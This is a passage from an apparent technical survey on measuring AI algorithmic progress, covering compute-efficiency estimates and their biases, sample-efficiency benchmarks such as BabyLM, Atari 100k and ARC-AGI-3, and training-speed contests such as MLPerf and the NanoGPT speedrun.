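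Removing Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 from the analysis lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. A critic had argued that the result depended on these two models, because their developers had made up for weak methods with huge amounts of compute and almost any later model would look efficient beside them. After the rerun, the critic accepted that this was wrong. The critic's other objection, that the average depends heavily on a few steep lines, holds up better. The separate lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI illustrates how steep lines arise with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

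The low and high estimates also measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, while MIRI included it and measured catch-up, which is how quickly anyone can match an existing capability. A follower can learn from the leader's outputs, so catching up takes less compute, but training the next frontier model does not. Catch-up is the right measure for predicting how soon a dangerous capability will spread, but not how quickly the frontier will advance.

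Reasoning models inflate the catch-up estimate. They work through a problem at length before answering, so they need more inference compute but can reach the same score with less training. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B in its reasoning mode beat Qwen2.5-72B with a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because its answers were much longer. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models for this reason, but the 16- and 60-fold estimates include them at their highest settings. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about tenfold in training efficiency on science and maths tests. A one-off gain of that size would account for much of the progress over a two-year period.

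Epoch AI's newsletter, written by the first author of the 2024 study, now puts the overall rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an interval of 2 to 200. These positions are closer than they look from the headline numbers. Both authors think the older threefold figure is too low once post-training is included.

The choice matters for policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives 3- to 60-fold. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years at 3-fold a year, but in less than seven months at 60-fold.

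### Hidden differences in quality

Release date and compute rise together, which by itself makes an estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Epoch AI repeated the 2024 analysis with updated data, the central estimate stayed at threefold a year but the interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a more serious problem with the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted. The formula makes the quality of methods depend only on the date, as if all developers had equally good methods at any given time. In reality, some developers have better methods than others, and developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

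The data term of the formula, B/D_eff^β, shows how this causes bias. Here D_eff is the effective data, D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)), and b is the yearly growth in data efficiency. The fit gives β and the product β × b, and dividing the product by β gives b. If developers with weaker methods compensate by using more data, extra data will seem to help less than it does, so β will come out too low and b too high. If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, β will come out too high and b too low.

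In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when better methods tended to be used with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to be used with more (+0.5). The real data suggest an overestimate. Experiments with fixed methods put β at around 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got about 0.04, which would make their estimated rate of progress roughly nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their sample.

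The full correction, which divides the whole rate by nine, can't be right. It would mean that required compute halved only about every six years, a gain of about threefold from 2012 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a 7.9-fold gain on tiny models. Some bias is likely, but much less than ninefold.

Mertens and colleagues avoid part of the problem by giving each developer its own term, so lasting differences between companies don't distort the estimated effect of compute. But if a company saves its best methods for its largest runs, the estimate will still include gains that came from better methods, which is another reason to doubt the 80–90% figure.

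### Why experiments find less progress

Ho and colleagues inferred a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues found only a 7.9-fold gain in their experiments on small models. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers raises the second figure to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the first.

Most of the gap closes if the Transformer's advantage keeps growing with scale, because a formula that depends only on the date treats that growth as steady progress from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 budgets, or 2.1-fold a year, which leaves a 6.5-fold gap. Their figure excludes data and tokenisers, and including the estimates for both would raise the gain to about 17,000-fold.

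This agreement isn't strong confirmation, because the extrapolated total is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. Better data also probably improves benchmark scores more than it improves prediction of a fixed text, which is what Ho and colleagues measured. Released models provide only a weak check. If the gains from better methods grow with scale, β should rise over time. Mertens and colleagues found a rise of 0.16 between their first and last periods, with a standard error of 0.19, which is compatible with no change or a large one.

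Other small-scale experiments also find slow progress. Patel and Han compared the 2019 combination of data and model recipes directly with the 2025 one and found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The gains they measured separately for data and model recipes multiply to 44-fold over the same period. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports about 1.6-fold a year from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with data and model size fixed.

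*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the most sceptical account. It estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and properly chosen settings, have improved efficiency less than tenfold, or around 30% a year. On this view, the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the Transformer's growing lead.

Byrnes also rejects a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, because Byrnes suspects it counts some hardware gains twice. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation may fall from 60% to 40% until its engineers restore it. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, on top of the extra chips, overstates the total.

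One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and Byrnes roughly doubled an earlier estimate in response. Another pointed out that the data include many Transformers of similar size from different years, so a regression should show if the later ones were no better. Others objected that reinforcement learning, which Byrnes treats as a separate kind of advance, lets small models match much larger ones and so counts as efficiency. This last objection is largely about definitions, but it explains much of the difference between Byrnes and MIRI, because Byrnes leaves out most of what has driven recent gains on benchmarks.

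As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small public program that trains a model to match GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The cost thus fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which is close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found. But Byrnes guesses that the drop combines sixfold cheaper hardware, a 2.5-fold gain from software tuned to that hardware, a fivefold gain from better learning algorithms and an eightfold gain from better data. Patel and Han's later experiments also found that data had contributed more than model recipes.

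## Comparing systems by how much data they need

Some developers will run short of data before they run short of compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year. In other fields, each example is expensive because somebody has to run a laboratory experiment or pay an expert to judge an answer.

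Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of performance. The most direct measure fixes a score and counts the examples or interactions that each system needs to reach it. Kim and colleagues express the result as a ratio:

data saving = D′ / D

D is the amount of data the new method used, and D′ is the amount the old method would need to match it. Together they give a multiplier like the one for compute, with tokens in place of FLOPs. Many researchers instead fix a small amount of data and compare scores, as *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) does. As with compute, the result is easier to measure but harder to interpret.

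### Saving data by spending compute

A developer can use extra computation to help a model learn more from the same text, most simply by training on it several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments in which up to four passes worked almost as well as fresh text, after which the gains shrank quickly. With too many passes the model overfits, which means it fits the training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting other text.

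Kim and colleagues tested how far compute can replace data. They allowed themselves only 200 million tokens of web text but as much computation as they liked. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, to about 30 times its usual value for the largest models. Loss now kept falling as models grew, along the curve

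L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this curve, no single model could get below 3.43. An ensemble could. Kim and colleagues trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, and three models of 300 million parameters were enough to beat that limit.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 | 1× |
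| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite compute. Among the models actually trained, the best single model reduced the data needed by a factor of 2.09, and the best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, reduced it by a factor of 3.75. The estimated savings held up in repeat experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but Llama 3.1 405B was trained on nearly 10,000 times as many.

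Training the ensemble took a lot of compute, about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP if each of the five models made 16 passes over the data, as the paper's rule for ensembles implies. At the Chinchilla ratio, the same compute would train a model of about a billion parameters on 21 billion tokens of fresh text, roughly 100 times what the experiment allowed. The ensemble is therefore a good method only for someone who has no more text.

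An ensemble also takes more compute to run, since every member processes every question. Distillation removes most of that extra compute. Kim and colleagues trained a single model of 300 million parameters partly on text written by an ensemble of eight such models, and the single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The largest data saving reported in "Pre-training under infinite compute" comes from giving Llama 3.2 3B extra training on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and then combined averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The paper calls this a 17.5-fold saving, but part of it comes from tuning. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the 73-billion-token model was trained without that change. Similarly, new optimizers looked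 twice as good as AdamW largely because AdamW had been poorly tuned.

### Language models on a child's budget of words

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits how much training text entrants can use and lets them choose almost everything else. The Strict track allows 100 million words, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. The larger limit is about as much language as a child hears by age 13.

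Entrants to the BabyLM Challenge could at first make as many passes over their training data as they liked. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that entries trained with more compute tended to score higher in the 2024 round. The organisers thought that making hundreds of passes was unlike anything a child experiences and gave rich laboratories an advantage. Since 2025 they have limited the total number of words a model can read during training to ten times its word budget, counting repeats.

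BabyLM still doesn't limit FLOPs, which is why *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses it to test learning from limited data. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that counting FLOPs would be harder for entrants than counting words, and that the entries probably don't use more computation than a child's brain does.

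Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, give average scores on language tasks for the 2025 entries and for the organisers' own baselines:

| System | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained in the ordinary way | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 (best variant) | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Best competition entry of 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

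The best entry trained on 10 million words beat GPT-2 trained on 100 million. On these tests, a better method more than made up for having a tenth of the data, though GPT-2 was a deliberately naive baseline. No entry trained on 100 million words matched the previous year's winner.

The winners mainly changed the training task. GPT-BERT learns to fill in hidden words as well as predict the next one. The 2025 winner in Strict-Small also hides words, and as training proceeds it increasingly picks the ones the model predicts least accurately. Hiding different words on each pass makes repeated passes over the same text more useful. Under the cap on how much text a model could read, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between compute and score in either text track.

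The 2026 round uses a different set of nine measures, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table. On 8 September, the highest score on the public Strict-Small leaderboard was 42.25, from a model developed by Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carries out research on its own. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system condensed passages into shorter restatements and used the saved words for more practice. The best model from any other team scored 41.80. This lead is small, and on one of the nine measures, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the leading models scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would score 37.5.

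The word limit also has a gap. Entrants may have an approved outside model write training text or give feedback. Its words count towards the budget when the entrant's model reads them, but the text the outside model was trained on does not. A 10-million-word entry can therefore benefit indirectly from trillions of words. The organisers close the most direct route: if an entrant copies the outside model's probabilities for each word, that model's training text counts too.

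### Two hours of Atari

Game-playing programs learn from interactions instead of text. The standard test of their sample efficiency, Atari 100k, gives a program 100,000 steps in each of 26 old video games. *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) equates 100,000 steps to just under two hours of play. The conventional test allows 50 million steps, or about 39 days.

Researchers put the games on one scale with the human-normalised score:

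(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1. The human scores come from a professional player and date from the early work on Atari, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

Averages of this score can mislead. The program in *Simulus* (2025) reached 778% of the human level in Boxing and 7% in Alien. The mean, 392%, is far from both. Results also vary from run to run. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports an average of 180 points in Bank Heist for an older method called SPR, with a 95% interval from 34 to 432. The two papers give different Battle Zone scores for DreamerV3, a well-known program, with 20,300 in *NASDAQ* and 12,250 in *Simulus*.

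The best program after two hours may not be the best after 39 days. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, compared older algorithms on both tests. Dueling, from 2016, estimates the average future reward of each action. C51, QRDQN and IQN estimate the whole range of possible rewards, which gives them more to learn, and algorithms of this type had led the long test. After 100,000 steps the order was different:

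| Algorithm | Median human-normalised score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| C51 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| QRDQN | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| IQN | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Dueling is far ahead by the median but slightly behind C51 by the mean, so the reversal is less clear-cut than Korkmaz suggests.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect reversals. In a simplified setting, the reward a learner loses over K rounds of play, compared with perfect play, grows roughly as

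d√K + √d × I × K

where d is the number of features the learner uses and I is the error that remains however long it trains. A simple learner has a small d and a large I. Take an invented simple learner with d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a complex one with d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 1,000 rounds the simple learner has lost about 630 points of reward and the complex one about 3,200. After a million rounds the losses are about 326,000 and 110,000, and the complex learner is ahead.

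Researchers who ignored this compared their methods with the wrong baselines. The paper that introduced DrQ, a method built on Dueling, reported an 82% gain over a version of Rainbow, an algorithm descended from the winners of the long test. Korkmaz found that DrQ's published score was only 11% above that of plain Dueling, and that a later reimplementation of DrQ scored below plain Dueling. Tuning also affects these comparisons. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) retuned Rainbow for short training and compared it with SimPLe, the method that came with the Atari 100k test. Rainbow scored much higher in some games (204% of the human level against 78% in Krull) and much lower in others (55% against 188% in Boxing).

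### Learning from a few attempts

Programs in the Atari test start from nothing. Agents built on language models start with a great deal of knowledge, and they can learn from a handful of attempts if they keep a record of those attempts in their context, the text they can see while working. The improvement disappears once the record is gone. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, found a way to make much of it permanent:

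1. The agent attempts a task several times, with the record of earlier attempts in its context.
2. The same model then rereads the record with hindsight. At each recorded point, it writes down what it would do next.
3. The researchers train a copy of the model to make those decisions without seeing the record.

They call this experience distillation, and they compared it with standard reinforcement learning on six text-adventure games and 749 software tasks. Each sample is one complete attempt at a task.

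| | Text adventures (average score) | Software tasks (solved at first try) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.5 | 5.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 17.7% |
| Experience distillation | 43.8 | 51.4% |
| Record kept in context | 45.6 | 76.4% |
| Samples saved over reinforcement learning | 57.2× | 9.6× |

The ratios in the last row compare the two methods at different scores. Reinforcement learning never reached 43.8 on the text adventures, so the saving at that score is at least 57-fold. At a score of 29.9, the saving could be smaller, because Gou and colleagues counted all the data from reinforcement learning's whole run, even if its best result came early.

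Experience distillation also uses compute to save data. Generating 16 sets of hindsight decisions per attempt instead of one raised the share of the in-context gain retained on the software tasks from 32% to 65%, with no new attempts. The extra compute is well worth using when each attempt takes a week in a laboratory, but not when an attempt is a quick test on a computer.

Most of what the agent learned was specific to the tasks it had practised. On 494 other software tasks, its success rate rose only from 4.6% to 8.8%.

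### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, made sample efficiency part of the definition of intelligence. Chollet argued that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice, so high skill is weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, with more credit for tasks that differ more from what it already knows. The definition doesn't include compute, though Chollet mentioned it as a possible addition. Under this definition, an ensemble that learns more from the same text is more intelligent, however much computation it uses.

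This is a reasonable account of what people mean by a quick learner, but it is often the wrong basis for choosing a system. A hospital that needs a program to read scans wants accurate readings and has little reason to care how many scans the program learned from. The definition is also hard to apply. There is no agreed unit for prior knowledge, and outsiders can't judge how new a task is to a language model whose training data is secret. Chollet's own test, ARC, gets around this by using puzzles that need only basic ideas people share, such as objects and counting, so it tests efficiency at the kinds of task people find natural.

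The latest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, measures efficiency directly. It consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal by acting. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, with 183 levels between them, and 110 that the organisers hold back. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the score counts every action from the first exposure, whether the player is exploring or carrying out a plan. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for a completed level:

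level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is roughly the median number among first-time human players who finished the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for that level. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count more, with the first weighted once, the second twice and so on. In a five-level game, an agent that completes the first three levels at the human rate scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on each of those levels, it scores 10%.

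Squaring makes the score a poor guide to how much an agent can do. An agent that finishes every level of a seven-level game with ten times the human number of actions scores 1%, while one that matches people on the first level and then gets stuck scores 1/28, or 3.6%. An agent also gains nothing by beating the human count by more than about 7%, so *VISTA* reports total actions as well.

Thinking between actions carries no penalty. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) distinguishes results on the hidden competition games, where a system has one graphics chip and nine hours, from results on the public games, where frontier models run without limits. The same score in the two settings can reflect very different amounts of compute. Money spent per task is a separate measure.

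### Words heard and tokens read

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the organisers of ARC-AGI-3, said they hoped the test would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. The test compares them fairly from the moment the game starts, but both already have a lot of experience by then.

The gap in total language experience between models and people looks very large. BabyLM's organisers note that Chinchilla was trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figure is over 100,000, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first round of the competition, puts the usual gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and reports that models still do worse than people on many tests.

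These ratios don't compare people and models at equal skill. Large models also learn law, programming and dozens of languages, and no 13-year-old knows all of these. At equal skill, the gap in data depends heavily on which skill is measured. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words, roughly a child's supply, came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a test of grammar. But they also cite a study in which models trained on that much data were well below children at understanding what a speaker implies.

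Besides words, children get information from what they see and touch, from moving, and from how people respond to them. Vision can't be essential, since blind children learn to speak too. Adding images to the training text hasn't helped language models much so far. Choshen and colleagues report that no BabyLM entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines. This is weak evidence, because few teams tried and captioned photographs convey little of what a child experiences.

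Children inherit a head start from evolution, but its size is uncertain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while Llama 3.1 405B's parameters take up about 800 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Genes therefore can't hold anything like a trained language model, but they could hold a very good learning method, since the program that trains a language model is also short. That method evolved over a vast number of lifetimes. Counting all of them as one child's data would be like counting every failed experiment in the history of machine learning as one model's data.

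Children may need less data than language models partly because they use more computation on each word, as Kim and colleagues did. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second (estimates differ by several orders of magnitude), it does about 4 × 10^23 in 13 years. That is 4 × 10^15 for each word heard, over a thousand times what Llama 3.1 405B used per word in training. Most of a child's brain activity has nothing to do with language, so the true ratio is lower. GPT-BERT's 100-million-word version took only about 10^18 FLOP to train, which fits the BabyLM organisers' view that entries use less computation than children.

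Whether pretraining should count as experience depends on the comparison. It makes no difference between two methods that start from the same pretrained model, as the two in Gou and colleagues' experiment appear to have done. It matters a great deal in ARC-AGI-3, where one model may have read far more about video games than another. Pretraining on billions of words also makes it possible for an agent to master a text adventure in 20 attempts. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that language models need 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training to form the circuits that let them learn from examples in their context. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 20 to 40 times BabyLM's larger word budget. A laboratory that already has the model and pays for every experiment can ignore the pretraining data, but a comparison of how efficiently machines and people learn has to include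 it, along with an adult player's decades of experience.

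## Comparing systems by how long training takes

A developer with plenty of data and compute may still be short of time, because rivals are about to release their own models or because the next experiment depends on the result of the current one. Wall-clock time is the time between the start and end of a training run, however many machines are running. To compare systems fairly on this measure, developers fix the task, the target performance and the permitted hardware, then time how long each system takes to reach the target.

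The target matters because many shortcuts, such as lower-precision arithmetic, speed up training but can make the model worse. Measuring the time taken to reach the target captures both effects in one number.

### From DAWNBench to MLPerf

Researchers at Stanford University launched DAWNBench, an early contest of this kind, in 2017. For image recognition, entrants had to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, with five guesses allowed per image, as in the AlexNet study. They could use any model and any hardware, and the organisers ranked time and cost separately. *Analysis of DAWNBench* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2019) reported that the fastest entries took less than three minutes. Repeated runs took similar times, and models tuned for speed did nearly as well on new images as models trained in the standard way. But since entrants could use as many chips as they liked, the ranking by time partly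 reflected how many chips each had.

DAWNBench later gave way to MLPerf Training, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs. It has two divisions:

- In the closed division, everyone trains the same model on the same data and may change only certain settings, such as the learning rate. This makes it mainly a test of chips and software.
- In the open division, entrants may change the model and the training method, but they must use the same data and reach the same target.

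Training times vary by chance, so entrants repeat each run, drop the fastest and slowest times and average the rest. MLPerf doesn't fix the number of chips, but it publishes the number with each result. NVIDIA's results for Llama 3.1 405B in the two rounds of 2025, all on its Blackwell chips, show why that number matters:

| Round | Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2,496 | 27.3 | 1,140 |
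| November 2025 | 2,560 | 18.8 | 800 |
| November 2025 | 5,120 | 10.0 | 850 |

Between June and November, NVIDIA cut training time by almost a third with nearly the same number of chips, partly by switching to 4-bit arithmetic. Doubling the number of chips then cut the time almost in half, to a record ten minutes, but used slightly more chip-hours.

These times cover only a short stretch of training. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train the full model, though on older chips.

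### Why finishing sooner takes more compute

Extra chips speed up training mainly by allowing larger batches. At each step, the training program calculates how every example in the batch would change the parameters, then applies the average. The average over a small batch is noisy, so a larger batch gives a better step. Once the average is accurate, more examples hardly improve it.

McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that this trade-off roughly follows the curve

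(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps needed to reach the target, and E is the number of examples processed in those steps. Smin is the fewest steps that could reach the target, using very large batches, and Emin is the fewest examples that could reach it, using very small ones. Compute is proportional to E. Training time is proportional to S if there are enough chips to process a batch of any size in the same time.

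If a developer wants to finish within 10% of the fewest possible steps, S/Smin is 1.1 and the first bracket is 0.1, so the second bracket must be 10. E/Emin is then 11, so the run processes 11 times the minimum number of examples.

| Batch size | Steps (× minimum) | Examples (× minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

The critical batch size is Emin/Smin, where Emin is the minimum number of training examples needed to reach a given performance and Smin is the minimum number of training steps. Increasing the batch from the critical size to ten times that size cuts training time by 45% but takes 5.5 times the compute. In practice, the time saved is usually smaller, because each step takes longer when more chips have to exchange their results.

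McCandlish and colleagues also found that the critical batch size grows as the loss falls. A developer can therefore save compute by starting with small batches and enlarging them as training proceeds.

If one run finishes in half the time of another but uses more chips, its method may be equally efficient or even less efficient. The ratio of their training times can be used to compare methods only when the hardware is the same.

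### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*) is a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware, eight H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. That target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2 model, which took him 45 minutes to train. Entrants can redesign the network, but it can use only about 124 million active parameters per token. They can't change the training or test text, or how it is split into tokens.

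| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's replication |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon optimizer |
| November 2024 | 5.0 min | Faster attention over longer texts |
| January 2025 | 3.0 min | Several changes to attention and the optimizers |
| March 2026 | 1.4 min | Many small changes |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 s | Large table of word sequences, 8-bit arithmetic and other changes |
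| October 2026 | 6.7 s | Hints from a lookup table |

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports the latest time, which is about 400 times faster than the original 45 minutes, compared with 68 times faster for the previous record.

Entrants must run their program often enough to show, at the 1% significance level, that its average loss meets the target. Otherwise a lucky run could set a record. The organisers also have to decide what to time. In early 2025, the training run took three minutes, and the clock excluded the roughly five minutes spent preparing the program for the chips. One setting saved about three seconds of training but added about 25 minutes of preparation, so Jordan banned it.

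### Where the speed came from

Gundlach used the AI model Claude to sort the records by their main innovation, such as architecture (the design of the network) or the optimizer, and found that architecture contributed most. Gundlach also used AI models to estimate how many operations each record took. Nearly all the gain came from doing fewer operations. Doing them faster, through better software or lower-precision arithmetic, contributed only about 1.1-fold from 2024 to early 2026.

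In Jordan's figures, training time had fallen 15-fold by early 2025, from 45 minutes to 3, and the number of training tokens had fallen about 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. If the compute per token stayed about the same, faster operations could explain only about a 1.1-fold speedup.

Systems work still mattered. An upgrade to PyTorch, the software that runs the training program, cut the record from 13.1 minutes to 12.0 on its own. The 1.1-fold figure is a net effect, and changes that reduce the number of operations can make each operation slower, as EfficientNet did. Engineers then have to recover the lost speed. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, which covers part of 2025, lists changes that saved roughly 28 seconds and attributes about 9 of those seconds to engineering.

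Karpathy's code was also well optimised from the start, which left less room for improvement. Gundlach estimates that faster operations had already cut the cost of training GPT-2 about 2.25-fold between 2019 and 2024, though the figure is so uncertain that the true gain could be negligible. Several records since Gundlach's analysis have relied heavily on 8-bit arithmetic and other engineering, so such work probably now accounts for a larger share of the speedup.

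The contest also makes progress look faster than it was. From May 2024 to March 2026, the record fell 31-fold, or about 6.5-fold a year. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records from that period by where their ideas came from:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from existing papers or software | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
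| Invented for the contest | 1.6× |

Most of the first 20 records applied existing techniques, so it makes sense to spread the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, as Gundlach did to get a rate of 1.6-fold a year. Invention became more common later, accounting for a third of the records after the first 20.

METR also rated how original each idea was. Simple or moderately difficult changes produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR placed all four in these groups. One agent found that the program had been ignoring a setting, something human contributors had missed for months.

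### A record from a lookup table

Brunborg cut the record training time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by using the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle. The CPUs process 37 billion tokens of training text to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as extra input and learns how much weight to give them.

The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear one to five times in those 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary text, such as stock phrases and advertisements.

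This is a real improvement in predicting web text, where repetition is common, but much weaker evidence that anyone can train a model with GPT-2's abilities in 6.7 seconds, since recalling a famous passage may not help with an unfamiliar question. The method also uses far more data than its rivals, with a table that draws on about 50 times as many tokens as the three-minute record used. A FLOP count would largely miss the work of building the table, because counting and looking up sequences involves little floating-point arithmetic.

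### From a small model to a large one

Jordan concedes that some of the contest's methods probably won't work at larger scale, but cites one test in their favour. In October 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the recipe matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, for $233. Karpathy's replication of that GPT-2 model had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same month's recipe was about 3.5 times faster than Karpathy's. The two tests have different targets, but the comparison suggests that much of the gain carried over to a model 12 times as large.

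That is still a tiny model by current standards. Gundlach suspects that some of the gains come from settings that work only at one size. Muon is an encouraging case because, as METR notes, the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it. But the optimizer experiments showed that an idea can remain useful in large models while saving less than it did in small ones.

Large training runs also have problems that barely arise on eight chips. A frontier developer has to split a model across thousands of chips, keep them supplied with data and recover when some fail. Gundlach thinks that much systems work mainly makes larger models possible, as the better designs do in Patel and Han's account.

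The fixed text also prevents gains from better data. Even a better tokeniser is against the rules, although an unofficial entry in January 2025 used one to finish in 2.77 minutes, faster than the official record at the time.

The clock measures only the winning program's run. METR warns that the record leaves out failed ideas, so nobody knows how much compute contributors used to find the ones that worked. *Show Your Work* raised the same problem about tuning.

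### Making times comparable across machines

Training times from different machines are hard to compare. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips over 168 hours. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model in 3.04 hours on eight H100s that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. Elapsed time fell 55-fold and chip-hours fell about 220-fold, but neither ratio measures the improvement in training methods alone, because the chips changed too.

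One solution is to count training steps instead of seconds, since step counts don't depend on the speed of the machine. The NanoGPT speedrun does this in a separate track for optimizers. In May 2026, Prime Intellect reported that AI agents had reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. But step counts don't include how long each step takes, so an optimizer that needs 2% fewer steps saves no time if each step takes 3% longer.

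*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) proposed reference system time, which accounts for how long each step takes. Researchers time one step of each method on an agreed reference machine, then multiply by the number of steps. They can do the full training run on any machine.

Suppose a step takes 0.5 seconds on the reference machine with the standard method and 0.6 seconds with a new one. A budget of 24 hours then allows 172,800 steps of the standard method but only 144,000 of the new one. With 28,800 fewer steps, the new method has to improve the model more per step to reach the same result.

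Kaddour and colleagues used budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours to test three kinds of method that had promised faster training:

- **Changing the network during training.** Layer stacking starts with a shallow network and adds layers, while layer dropping skips some layers.
- **Choosing examples.** Selective backprop and RHO loss concentrate on the examples that should teach the model most.
- **New optimizers.** Lion and Sophia are rivals to AdamW.

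In experiments with BERT and T5, two older language models, the gains promised by new training methods largely vanished against a baseline whose learning rate fell all the way to its final value within the training budget. Stopping a 24-hour baseline run after 12 hours gives a worse model than the standard method could have produced with a schedule planned for 12 hours, so a new method tuned for 12 hours can beat it without being more efficient.

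When a method chooses which examples to learn from, the program first has to evaluate the candidates. Reference system time includes this work, but a count of the examples used for learning does not.

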